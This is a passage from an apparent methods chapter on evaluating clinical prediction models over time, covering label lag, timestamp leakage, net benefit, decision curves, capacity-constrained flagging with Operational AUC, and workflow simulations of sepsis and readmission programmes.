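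Label lag, the delay before an outcome is known, is easy to overlook when the archive already contains every outcome. de Oliveira, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation*, replayed 7,098 transplants from the Brazilian state of São Paulo. They trained on four years of transplants, tested on the fifth and then moved the window forward. They left out the most recent transplants so that every patient had a full year of follow-up, but they left no gap between training and test years. A model tested from January would therefore have learned from patients transplanted the previous December, whose 12-month survival nobody could yet have known. With a gap, the models would have had to use older data. Their performance was unimpressive even without one, with an AUROC below 0.70 in every window and 0.599 in the last.

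### What random splits concealed

The broadest comparison of training windows still relies on historical data. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) introduced EMDOT, a replay framework that trains a model at each simulated launch date, then tests it on the current period and every later one. They compared training on all earlier data with training on a sliding window of the last four periods. A period was a month for the COVID-19 data and a year for everything else. The last column below gives the results for logistic regression, except for the X-rays, where the model was a neural network.

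| Data | Outcome | Years | Records | Better training window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer registries: breast | 5-year survival | 1975–2013 | 462,023 | All history, for models 8 to 22 years old |
| US cancer registries: colon | 5-year survival | 1975–2013 | 254,112 | Little difference |
| US cancer registries: lung | 5-year survival | 1975–2013 | 457,695 | All history, for models 8 to 22 years old |
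| National COVID-19 hospital cases | Death | 2020–2022 | 941,140 | Sliding, at every age |
| COVID-19 patients, southwestern Pennsylvania | 90-day death | 2020–2022 | 35,293 | All history |
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care in Boston | Death in intensive care | 2009–2020 | 53,050 | All history, after the first year |
| US liver transplant waiting list | 180-day death | 2005–2017 | 143,709 | All history, after the first year |
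| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 14 findings | 2010–2018 | 376,204 | All history, after the first year |

Zhou and colleagues also cut the full history to the size of the sliding window to test whether old data helped because of its age or its quantity. In the Pennsylvania, MIMIC and transplant data, most of the full history's advantage disappeared, so it came mainly from having more patients. The national COVID-19 data had so many cases and so few inputs that extra patients added little, and recent patients were more useful.

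They also scored models in the usual way, splitting patients from all years at random between training and testing. These models mostly had higher AUROCs than any model someone could have built by the date in question, because their training data included later patients.

The random split also hid sudden changes in performance. For lung cancer, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.894 on the random split. In the replay, AUROC jumped in 1983 and 1988, when the registries introduced new fields for the extent of disease, and many models dropped sharply around 2003, when the registries withdrew the 1988 fields. Models trained after 1988 on the full history avoided the drop because they had also learned from patients diagnosed before those fields existed, and so depended less on the fields.

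On random splits, a neural network narrowly beat logistic regression for colon cancer (0.869 to 0.863) and lung cancer (0.898 to 0.894). In the replay, however, the neural network fell behind once the models were about four or five years old.

EMDOT's cancer results also don't account for label lag. At each simulated date, the models were trained on patients diagnosed that same year, whose five-year survival would not yet have been known. A real model launched in 1990 could have used only patients diagnosed by about 1985, so by EMDOT's measure it would already have been five years old at launch. By that age, the neural network's advantage for colon and lung cancer was roughly gone, so a hospital might never have benefited from it.

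The stable results for MIMIC-IV and the chest X-rays are weak evidence that intensive care models keep performing well over time. To protect privacy, both databases give only a three-year range for each patient's date, which may smooth out abrupt changes.

### Stable ranking with a moving PPV

EMDOT measured how well models rank patients, but staff act on flags raised when a patient's predicted risk crosses a threshold. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system with more than 400,000 patients, wanted to identify adults with COVID-19 who would benefit from Paxlovid, an antiviral that costs about $1,500 a course. *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model* (Coley, Hays and colleagues, 2025) used data on 67,530 infections in 64,529 patients from April 2020 to September 2022. The outcome was hospitalisation or death from any cause within 14 days, which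 followed 1,378 infections (2.0%).

The final model was a logistic regression with 19 predictors, including age, vaccinations and existing illnesses. In cross-validation, which mixed infections from the whole period, its AUROC was 0.825. Flagging the top 10% of scores gave a sensitivity of 48% and a PPV of 9.9%.

The team then replayed the pandemic records in two-month steps. They trained a model on infections up to September 2020 and tested it on those from October and November, then trained another on infections up to November and tested it on those from December and January, and so on. Each time, they set the threshold at the score that would have flagged the highest-scoring 10% of the training infections.

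AUROC stayed fairly stable, but performance at the threshold varied. Sensitivity ranged from under 30% to over 50%. PPV was 15% to 22% from October 2020 to mid-2021, then fell, and it stayed below 7% for the last six months. The share of infections flagged was well under the intended 10% throughout the final year.

Much of the fall in PPV comes from the fall in the event rate. The last column below uses the PPV formula given earlier to calculate the PPV expected for each year's infections if sensitivity and the false positive rate had stayed at their cross-validated values of 48.4% and 9.2%.

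| Year | Infections | Hospitalised or died | Events per 1,000 | PPV expected from the event rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,237 | 394 | 42.7 | 19% |
| 2021 | 16,204 | 616 | 38.0 | 17% |
| 2022 | 42,089 | 368 | 8.7 | 4% |

A model that ranked patients equally well every year would therefore have lost about three-quarters of its PPV by 2022, because serious illness had become rarer.

Sensitivity and the number of flags changed because the scores fell. In the final model, three vaccine doses reduce a patient's predicted odds by 72% compared with no vaccination, so a predicted risk of 8% becomes 2.4%. When most patients' scores fall together, their order and the AUROC change little. But fewer patients reach a threshold set on an earlier, less vaccinated group, so the model misses more of those who become seriously ill.

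Retraining every two months did not prevent this. With an expanding window, scores from the early pandemic still influenced the threshold long after vaccination had become common. A threshold based only on recent scores would have kept the flag rate closer to 10%, although PPV would still have fallen with the event rate. Kaiser Permanente Washington now resets thresholds from recent scores, monitors the share of infections flagged and recalibrates the predictions.

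The health system uses the model for patients aged 18 to 64 without chronic lung disease or weakened immunity, since the others already had priority for treatment. Among 18,717 infections in this group from April to November 2022, 89 led to hospitalisation or death. Flagging the 10% with the highest predicted risk would have caught 27% of those 89, with a PPV just above 1%. These figures are more relevant to the model's current use than the 48% and 9.9% from the full sample, which included older and sicker patients and the worst of the pandemic.

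### Frozen and retrained models in recent replays

Two emergency department replays from 2026 directly compare frozen and retrained versions of models that predict which patients will need admission. Adding up the patients' probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed that day, so poor calibration causes errors in the bed forecast.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on triage data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it over 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model's AUROC averaged 0.875, higher than the 0.860 on its training data, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Part of that rise was inevitable, because a model's total forecast almost always matches the total for the patients it was trained on. Most of the deterioration during the replay came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months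 raised the average AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892, so the more frequent retraining did not improve ranking.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that both ranking and bed forecasts got worse when the model stayed frozen:

| | AUROC, 2019 | AUROC, 2024 | Daily bed error, 2019 | Daily bed error, 2024 |
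|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.852 | 0.799 | 2.73 | 10.6 |
| Retrained weekly | 0.851 | 0.838 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

From 2022 the frozen model increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated at higher risk. Weekly retraining had the lowest average bed error over the whole replay, at 2.57, but monthly retraining was not significantly worse, at 2.73. Such frequent updates make sense here because the hospital soon knows whether a child was admitted. For the 90-day outcome in the calendar above, each weekly update would only add one more week of patients, seen about three months earlier.

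*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) also found a calibration problem, using a registry of intensive care units in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. When the researchers tested a model on a later period, discrimination held and the calibration slope stayed near 1, but the intercept moved, so the overall level of predicted risk no longer matched the death rate. Fifteen of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death differed significantly between the two periods, but the researchers think these changes partly cancelled each other out. A replay that recorded only AUROC would have missed the calibration problem, while tracking individual risk factors would have made it look worse than it was.

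### Errors that flatter a replay

Timestamps in hospital archives often make it hard to establish what a model would have seen at the time. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe more than 40 problems with such data, several of which let information from the future into a model:

| Entry | Time in the archive | When software could first use it |
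|---|---|---|
| Nurse's wound care note | 08:20, the estimated time of the visit | 10:13, when the nurse typed it |
| Routine nursing task done at 09:12 | 08:00, the scheduled time | 11:31, after the round |
| Positive blood culture | When the nurse took the blood | Often more than a day later |
| Diagnosis code | Attached to the admission, usually with no time | Usually after discharge |

Albu and colleagues recommend dating the model's inputs by when each entry reached the system, and the outcome by the clinically relevant time, such as when a nurse took the blood. If an entry has a date but no time, the cautious choice is to assume it arrived at the end of that day.

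Later corrections to a record are hard to undo in a replay. A laboratory may issue a preliminary result, update it and then validate it, while the archive keeps only the final value and the time of the last change. Filtering by the time of the blood sample would give the model the corrected value too early, while filtering by the time of the last change would withhold a preliminary result that clinicians could already see. Correcting errors by hand creates the same problem, since nobody will do that for the live model.

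Diagnosis codes can greatly inflate a model's measured performance, because coders finalise them after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in hospital from billing codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV. Their three models had AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, and codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. They had split the admissions by date, so testing on later patients does not prevent the inflation. Codes marked "present on admission" have the same problem, because coders also add that label after discharge. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's codes.

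A model can also perform worse when its training and test records are dated differently. *EHR2Trace* (2026) predicted deaths among 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients, using either back-dated histories or histories limited to what was available at the time. Training on either kind and testing on the other reduced performance. A hospital that trains a model on back-dated records and then runs it on live ones creates this mismatch.

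Tuning on future periods is a less visible error. Settings, inputs, thresholds and the averages used to fill in missing values should come from data before the simulated launch date. Zhou and colleagues followed this rule for model settings, choosing them on patients from each training period. But a team that replays ten versions of a model over 2021 to 2025 and reports the best has still used the 2025 results to choose it. The team can avoid this by setting 2025 aside, choosing a version on the earlier years and then replaying 2025 once with that version.

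Researchers may also select test patients using later events. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model for heart patients that selects them by discharge code or by a later transfer to the cardiology ward, neither of which is known on arrival. *EHR2Trace* included only admissions of at least 72 hours, a condition nobody could check early in the stay. A similar error is to set the prediction time by counting back from the outcome, such as scoring patients exactly 24 hours before they died. In live use, the time of the outcome is unknown, and the model must also score patients when their risk is less obvious.

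The Kaiser Permanente Washington replay has a milder form of this problem. Coley and colleagues reasonably excluded patients who received outpatient antivirals, because treatment changes the risk they wanted to predict, but nobody knows at diagnosis who will get the drug. Paxlovid became available in December 2021 and the health system prioritized high-risk patients for it, so the exclusion probably removed more high-risk patients from 2022 than from earlier years. Some of the fall in the event rate and PPV may therefore come from the study's design.

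Albu and colleagues suggest a test for timing errors in the software that prepares the data. The team processes a complete admission in one go, then processes it again step by step, adding only the data available at each prediction time. Both runs should give the same inputs at every step. A difference means the software is using later data, perhaps through a time zone error or a badly joined table. The test cannot detect a false timestamp in the archive, because both runs would rely on it. To detect one, the team needs to compare the archive with data captured live, which it can do during a silent run.

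## Choosing thresholds and models when staff time is limited

A hospital choosing a threshold from replay results must decide how many needless visits it would accept to catch one more deterioration, and what to do when staff can't visit every flagged patient. Net benefit addresses the first question, and extensions of it address the second.

### Deriving net benefit

Suppose a visit does an amount of good *B* if the patient is going to deteriorate and an amount of harm *H* if not, mainly by wasting the nurse's time. For a patient with risk *r*, the expected gain from a visit is *rB* − (1 − *r*)*H*. Let *p* be the risk at which this gain is zero, so that acting is only just worthwhile. Then *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, and

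*H* ÷ *B* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Across *N* patients, the total gain is the number of true positives (TP) times *B*, minus the number of false positives (FP) times *H*. Dividing by *N* and by *B* gives

net benefit = TP/*N* − FP/*N* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

A nurse who thinks a visit is worthwhile at a risk of 10% accepts nine needless visits for each needed one, so net benefit subtracts one-ninth of a true positive for each false positive. The cohort of 1,000 patients has 40 true positives and 95 false positives, which gives a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.095 ÷ 9 = 0.029. This is equivalent to catching 29 deteriorations per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

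The value of *p* is a judgement about harms, and it can come from asking people what they would do. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

Trial results can also supply *p*. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model at Stanford Hospital that flags medical inpatients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The researchers used costs from a randomised trial of palliative care consultations to estimate that the conversation saves $8,472 when it is appropriate and wastes $3,324 when it is not. Those figures imply a *p* of 3,324 ÷ (3,324 + 8,472),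 or 28%. The researchers acknowledge that spending is a convenient but limited measure, since the conversation is meant to give patients the care they want.

### Reading a decision curve

Clinicians often disagree about *p*, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values. It compares the model with two simple strategies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference". For the ward score, with its cut-off fixed, some points on the curve are:

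| *p* | Ward score | Visit everyone | Visit no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.029 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.016 | −0.188 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.001 | −0.357 | 0 |

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using the model is better than acting on no one when the PPV is above *p*, and better than acting on everyone when the event rate among unflagged patients is below *p*. On the ward, the PPV is 29.6% and 10 of the 865 unflagged patients (1.2%) deteriorate, so using the score is the best of the three options for any *p* between 1.2% and 29.6%.

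A model with a high AUROC may have only a small advantage over treating everyone. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, has an AUROC of 0.91, but its net benefit at its 10% threshold is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for sending every woman for advanced surgery. Nearly half the women had cancer, so sending them all for surgery was already a strong strategy.

Poor calibration can remove the advantage. If a model overestimates risk, it flags patients whose true risk is below *p*. This can push the PPV below *p*, and using the model is then worse than acting on no one. If the model underestimates risk, it can miss so many high-risk patients that acting on everyone would be better. Calibration drift can therefore make a model harmful even if its AUROC stays the same.

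*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) warns against comparing or adding up net benefit across different values of *p* without further assumptions, so the area under a decision curve is not a sound overall score. It also suggests plotting the highest net benefit the model could reach after recalibration, which shows whether a poor result comes from how the model ranks patients or only from the size of the predicted risks. Hoessly adds that a decision curve is an estimate from a sample and needs confidence bands.

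Van Calster and colleagues list net benefit with a decision curve as essential to report. But *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that few studies in that field include a decision curve. In one large comparison that did, machine learning had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### When staff can review only 50 of 135 flags

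The net benefit of 0.029 applies only if the nurse visits all 135 flagged patients. If the nurse has time for only 50 and picks them at random, about 15 will be true positives and 35 false positives, and net benefit falls to 0.011.

If the nurse instead visits the 50 patients with the highest scores, net benefit depends on how well the score ranks patients within the flagged group. Suppose 24 of the 50 deteriorate. Net benefit is then 0.024 − 0.026 ÷ 9 = 0.021, almost twice as high as with random choice, for the same amount of work. If the score ranked flagged patients no better than chance, net benefit would stay at 0.011, and if all 40 true positives were in the top 50, it would be 0.039. A points total such as NEWS2 gives many patients the same score, so a hospital may need a finer score to pick out the top 50.

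In this calculation, *p* stays at 10% even though the cut-off is stricter, because the staff shortage changes who gets a visit but not how much harm a needless visit does. In an ordinary decision curve, the weight on false positives rises with the cut-off, so reading the curve at the stricter cut-off would penalise them too heavily.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the net benefit achievable with limited resources "realized net benefit". They distinguish an absolute constraint, such as having only three intensive care beds, from a relative one, where more capacity is available at a higher price. In their example of a relative constraint, the hospital can convert surgical beds to intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive carries a larger penalty.

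On the ward, a relative constraint could be a second nurse who is borrowed from a busy unit and whose visits are worthwhile only for patients with a risk above 25%. If this nurse visits the next 20 patients on the list and six of them deteriorate, net benefit rises by 0.006 − 0.014 ÷ 3, or about 0.001. The gain is small because the patients with the highest predicted risk have already had a visit.

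Jung and colleagues found the same diminishing returns at Stanford. In their simulation, staff with time for one advance care planning conversation a day achieved just under half of the best possible benefit. Five a day achieved nearly all of it, because four or more suitable patients rarely arrived on the same day. But conversations with incorrectly flagged patients cost money in the simulation without counting toward the daily limit, so the simulation probably understated how much a tight limit reduces the benefit.

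### Modelling who gets a limited slot

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a setting in which low-risk people take slots from high-risk ones. Even without a flag, each person has a baseline chance *b* of asking for service, or of a clinician deciding to provide it. A flag raises that chance by a lift *d* but does not guarantee service. If requests exceed slots, the slots go to requesters at random.

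With *N* people and a share *f* flagged,

expected requests = *N* × (*b* + *df*)

average risk per request = (*b* × average risk of everyone + *df* × average risk of those flagged) ÷ (*b* + *df*).

The value served is the average risk per request times the number of requests or the number of slots, whichever is smaller. When risk means the chance of the outcome, this is the expected number of true positives who get a slot. The formulas use the average number of requests and ignore chance variation, so they are most accurate for large groups.

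Their worked example has 100 people, a baseline chance of 0.1 and a lift of 0.5. True risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. If it flags the top 40%, expected requests are 100 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 30. The average risk is 0.5 overall and 0.8 among those flagged, so the average per request is (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.3 = 0.70. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

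| Share flagged | Expected requests | Average risk per request | Value served with 40 slots | Value served with 10 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 17.8 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 0.58 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With 40 slots, flagging 40% of people leaves ten slots unused. Flagging 60% fills them all and raises the value served from 21 to 26. Flagging more than 60% adds requests from people at lower risk, who take slots from some of those at higher risk.

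With ten slots, the baseline requests alone fill the hospital's capacity, so a hospital that flagged just enough people to fill its slots would flag no one and serve a value of 5.0. Flagging 30% raises this to 7.1, because most requests then come from high-risk people. Flagging 40% serves 7.0, about 1% less, because the extra people flagged are still at well above average risk. Flagging no one, by contrast, loses 30% of the attainable value in this example.

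Chan and colleagues prove a general rule for their model. The hospital calculates the share of people it must flag to fill its slots and the share that gives the highest average risk per request, then flags the larger share. In the example, the second share is about 29%. Crowding out does more damage when risk is less evenly spread. In another of their examples, where about 30% of people are at high risk and most of the rest are at low risk, flagging just enough people to fill the slots lost up to 40% of the attainable value.

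The model's operational value is what the service delivers with flags minus the 5.0 it delivers without them. At the best threshold, the model adds 21 with 40 slots but only 2.1 with 10.

### Choosing between models with Operational AUC

A hospital may also have to choose between models. Suppose that, of the 50 patients who deteriorate, one model finds 24 in its top 50 scores and 38 in its top 135, while another finds 20 and 40. The first is better for a nurse with time for 50 visits, and the second for a team with time for 135. AUROC gives weight to every threshold, including those the hospital would never use, so the model with the higher AUROC can find fewer of these patients in the number of visits staff have time to make.

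Chan and colleagues propose an alternative called Operational AUC. For each level of capacity the hospital expects, they find the model's best threshold and calculate

*c* × (*b* + *d* × sensitivity) ÷ (*b* + *df*),

where *c* is the number of slots per person. They then average the results over the expected levels of capacity. In the ten-slot example, *c* is 0.1, the best share to flag is about 30%, and sensitivity at that share is 51%. The formula gives 0.142. Multiplying by 100 people and by the average risk of 0.5 gives the 7.1 in the table.

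The two measures can disagree only if the models' ROC curves cross, because a model with higher sensitivity at every flagged share does better on both. Even if the curves cross, the measures agree when no one gets service without a flag and capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to enough for everyone who would respond, because the hospital then uses every threshold equally. They are likely to disagree when capacity stays within a narrow range. Baseline requests further narrow the range of thresholds the hospital uses by setting a minimum share to flag, 29% in the example, however few slots there are.

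Operational AUC measures a model's value directly, so the model with the highest operational AUC is the most valuable one, provided the inputs are right. To calculate it, a hospital must estimate the baseline chance, the lift and the distribution of capacity, none of which it needs for AUROC.

### The sepsis simulation

Chan and colleagues applied the method to 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. They simulated a workflow the hospital system was considering, in which an alert adds a patient to a watch list and a physician assistant covering 200 patients checks as many patients as time allows during a shift. Success meant reaching a patient with sepsis within eight hours. They varied the number of checks per shift from 10 to 100 and averaged the results over 8,000 simulated shifts.

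Chan and colleagues compared the best threshold with two fixed ones, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients and had sensitivities of 66% and 78%. They chose the fixed thresholds to represent a hospital that wants a minimum sensitivity without too many alerts. With these thresholds, the expected number of sepsis patients checked in time (the efficacy) was up to 40% lower than with the best threshold. To make up a 40% loss without changing the threshold, the hospital would need about 67% more checks.

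The choice of model also affected how many sepsis patients staff reached. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.826, and a model that Chan and colleagues trained had 0.806. With 10 to 30 checks per shift, staff using Chan and colleagues' model reached 13.1% more sepsis patients on average and up to 22.8% more. This model had higher sensitivity at the strict thresholds that suit such limited capacity. When checks are scarce, its best threshold flags about nine of the 200 patients, compared with 16 for Epic's model.

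The 40% figure is an upper limit, and it depends on the hospital's current threshold. A threshold that flags 40 or 80 of 200 patients every shift is loose for a watch list that one person monitors, and a hospital that already uses a stricter threshold would probably gain less. The comparison of the two models also comes from a single health system. The simulated shifts all draw on the same test data, so repeating the simulation thousands of times does not show whether the models would rank the same way elsewhere. The study defined sepsis by the Adult Sepsis Event criteria, while Epic built its model around Sepsis-3, which may have put Epic's model at a disadvantage.

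### Testing the assumptions

In the ten-slot example, allocating slots at random affects the value served more than the exact threshold does. If staff instead see the highest-scoring requesters first, the value served rises by about two, to 9.2, as long as the hospital flags at least the top 17%. Flagging 30% of people instead of 40% adds only 0.1. A nurse could work this way with a ranked list at the start of a shift, but it is harder when alerts arrive through the day, because the nurse doesn't know at 09:00 who will need a visit at 14:00.

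Chan and colleagues tested this assumption in the sepsis simulation by giving half or all of the checks to the highest-scoring patients. The threshold they had derived for random allocation stayed close to the best one, except when there were very few checks. The fixed thresholds lost up to 50%.

The sepsis simulation's assumption about how staff respond to flags is less well supported. It uses the same baseline of 0.1 and lift of 0.5 as the 100-person example, so staff check 60% of flagged patients within the shift. These values came from consulting a clinician at NewYork-Presbyterian, not from measured behaviour, and the nurses at Duke ignored most advisories.

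Suppose the lift in the 100-person example is 0.1, so that only 20% of flagged people get as far as a request. A hospital with 40 slots that flags 60% of people, the best choice under the original figures, would receive 16 requests, leave 24 slots empty and achieve a value of 9.2 instead of the expected 26. With ten slots, flagging 30% is still almost the best choice, but the model's contribution falls from 2.1 to 0.8. An error in the lift can therefore make the forecast of operational value badly wrong even when it barely affects the choice of threshold. A hospital could estimate the lift and the request rate without a flag by comparing how often staff visit similar patients with and without a flag.

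The basic model also gives everyone the same baseline chance of service. On a ward, clinicians are more likely to check on patients who look ill, even without an alert. Chan and colleagues extended the model to allow for this. When high-risk groups have a higher baseline chance of service, crowding out is less of a problem and the best policy flags fewer people. But the flags also add less, because staff would have seen more of those patients anyway.

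Another limitation is that this model counts no harm from a needless visit beyond the slot it uses. With 100 checks per shift, the method would flag 160 of the 200 patients for possible sepsis, just to fill the physician assistant's time. Net benefit accounts for the harm of needless visits. Suppose that in the 100-person example, with 40 slots, a visit is worthwhile only above a risk of 50%, so a false positive does as much harm as a true positive does good. Flagging 60% of people gives 26 true positives and 14 false positives, for a net gain of 12. Flagging 50% gives a net gain of 12.5 and leaves five slots empty. Staff with spare time usually have other useful work, so filling every slot should not be a goal in itself.

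### Ranking by risk or by expected benefit

Patients differ in how much they gain from a visit, which limited the earlier formula for prevented outcomes and also affects who should get a slot. Suppose a visit would cut one patient's risk of deteriorating from 60% to 57%, and another's from 30% to 18%. Ranking by risk would give the slot to the first patient, even though visiting 100 patients like the second would prevent 12 deteriorations, compared with three for 100 patients like the first.

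The alternative is to rank patients by expected treatment effect, the difference between a patient's expected outcome with and without the action. Chan and colleagues' method allows this because its score can represent the benefit of serving someone, but their sepsis simulation used the risk of sepsis as the score.

Ranking by risk works well if the people at highest risk also benefit most. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested whether they do, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered acupuncture for chronic headache, liquorice for sore throat after surgery, grants to very poor families in India, job training, and class sizes in Tennessee schools. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but the estimates were very uncertain. Choosing people by risk tended to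 do better than choosing at random, though the confidence intervals overlapped in every trial.

The class-size trial was the only one in which ranking people by estimated treatment effect was clearly better than ranking them by risk. In the others, the data were too limited to show a clear difference. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a far more accurate model by letting the ranking use each person's actual outcome, and ranking by effect did better in all five trials. The simulation probably exaggerates the gain, because no real model could have this information and the ranking also benefits from chance differences between people.

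A much larger experiment outside medicine shows that targeting the people at highest risk can backfire. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a trial of reminders to renew financial aid, involving more than 53,000 college students. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and the reminders helped most among students with a middling chance of renewing. In one year, reminding everyone raised early applications by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. By the study's estimate, reminding the best-chosen half would achieve about 75% of that gain, compared with 50% for a random half. In a hospital, the equivalent of the students least likely to renew would be patients whom it is too late to help.

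Ranking patients by effect is hard mainly because hospitals lack the data. A hospital can estimate a patient's risk from ordinary records, but it cannot observe the same patient both with and without the visit. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect, but finding out who benefits more takes far more patients. If a trial's patients are split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half as large takes about 16 times as many. The trial that sent sepsis warnings to pharmacists had about 600 patients, which is unlikely to be enough.

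Ordinary hospital records cover many more patients than trials do, but doctors treat the sickest first, which can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Sharma and Wilder found that choosing patients by estimated treatment effect usually worked at least as well as choosing them by risk, even when the estimates were fairly biased, provided that effects were predictable. But they created the bias by deleting trial participants according to their estimated benefit, and hospital records may be biased in a different way.

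For most hospitals, risk is therefore still the practical basis for flagging patients, with adjustments where there is good evidence about benefit. A hospital can exclude patients already receiving the treatment and prioritise groups that gained more in large trials. It can also randomise whether borderline patients trigger an alert, which would produce evidence about who benefits with little harm to care. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* proposes a similar compromise, combining predictions of the outcome, which are easier to make accurately, with estimates of the intervention's effect, which are closer to what the decision requires.

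## Simulating the workflow patient by patient

Net benefit and the formulas for limited slots use averages, so they leave out when patients and staff are in the hospital. A nurse who works only on Mondays will miss a patient who has surgery on Tuesday and goes home on Thursday, however well the model ranks that patient. A workflow simulation follows each patient through the hospital and counts how often this happens. The usual method is discrete-event simulation, which represents care as a series of separate events, such as an arrival, a new score or a visit.

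### A small example by hand

Suppose a nurse visits surgical patients to reduce their risk of readmission. The nurse works only on Wednesdays and has time for two visits.

| Patient | Surgery | Discharge | Risk of readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday | Wednesday | 5% |
| B | Monday | Thursday | 30% |
| C | Tuesday | Friday | 20% |
| D | Tuesday | Wednesday | 10% |
| E | Thursday | Friday | 25% |

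The simulation repeats the same steps until the records run out:

1. Move to the next day on which the nurse works.
2. List the patients who have a score that day and have not yet had a visit.
3. Rank them by score and select as many as the nurse has time for.
4. Work out how many readmissions the visits prevent.
5. Add the day's costs and outcomes to the running totals.

If the model scores patients from the day of surgery, the nurse can choose among A, B, C and D, and visits B and C, who would together have 0.50 readmissions on average. If a second model gives every patient the same score, but only on the day of discharge, the nurse can choose only A and D, who would together have 0.15 readmissions on average. If visits prevent one in ten of these readmissions, the first model prevents 0.05 and the second 0.015. The second model therefore prevents less than a third as many readmissions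 as the first, although both have the same AUROC.

Step 4 can be done in two ways. The simpler way, used here, multiplies expected readmissions by the chance of success. The other draws a random number for each visit to decide whether the visit works, then repeats the simulation many times because chance can skew a single run. Random draws are useful when one patient's outcome affects another's care, for example by freeing a bed.

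### Inputs and their sources

Dorosan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 21 studies that simulated care with a decision-support tool. The studies took their inputs from published literature, clinical experience, past records and trials. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, used most of these sources to simulate a readmission programme at a UCLA hospital:

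| Input | Where a hospital can get it | Choice in the UCLA study |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals and discharges | Dated hospital records | 19,331 surgical admissions, 2017–2018 |
| Scores and when each appears | A replay | Four models, two of them usable only on the day of discharge |
| Staff schedule and capacity | Rosters and interviews | Eight patients a day, on one, two or five days a week |
| Share of selected patients whom staff see | Logs from similar alerts, or a pilot | 100% |
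| Effect of a visit | Trials of the same action | Prevents 10% of readmissions |
| Cost of a readmission | Local accounts or national averages | National average for the patient's diagnosis |
| Cost of staff | Payroll | $600 a working day, or $750 on the five-day schedule |

The study does not report the daily staff costs directly, so they are calculated from its totals over 847 simulated days. The first two inputs came from the records, but the effect of a visit and the share of patients seen are assumptions.

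### Four readmission models and three schedules

Of the 19,331 admissions, 969 (5.0%) led to an unplanned readmission through the emergency department within 30 days. Mišić and colleagues compared two established scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, with two logistic regressions they had trained on admissions from 2013 to 2016, one with laboratory results and one without. Both regressions could score a patient from the day of surgery, whereas LACE and HOSPITAL need the length of stay, which the hospital knows only on the day of discharge.

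Each working day, the simulated provider saw the eight highest-risk patients who had a score and no previous visit. The table shows how many of the patients seen were later readmitted, which the study calls "readmissions anticipated".

| Model | AUROC | Monday only | Monday and Wednesday | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.728 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
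| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

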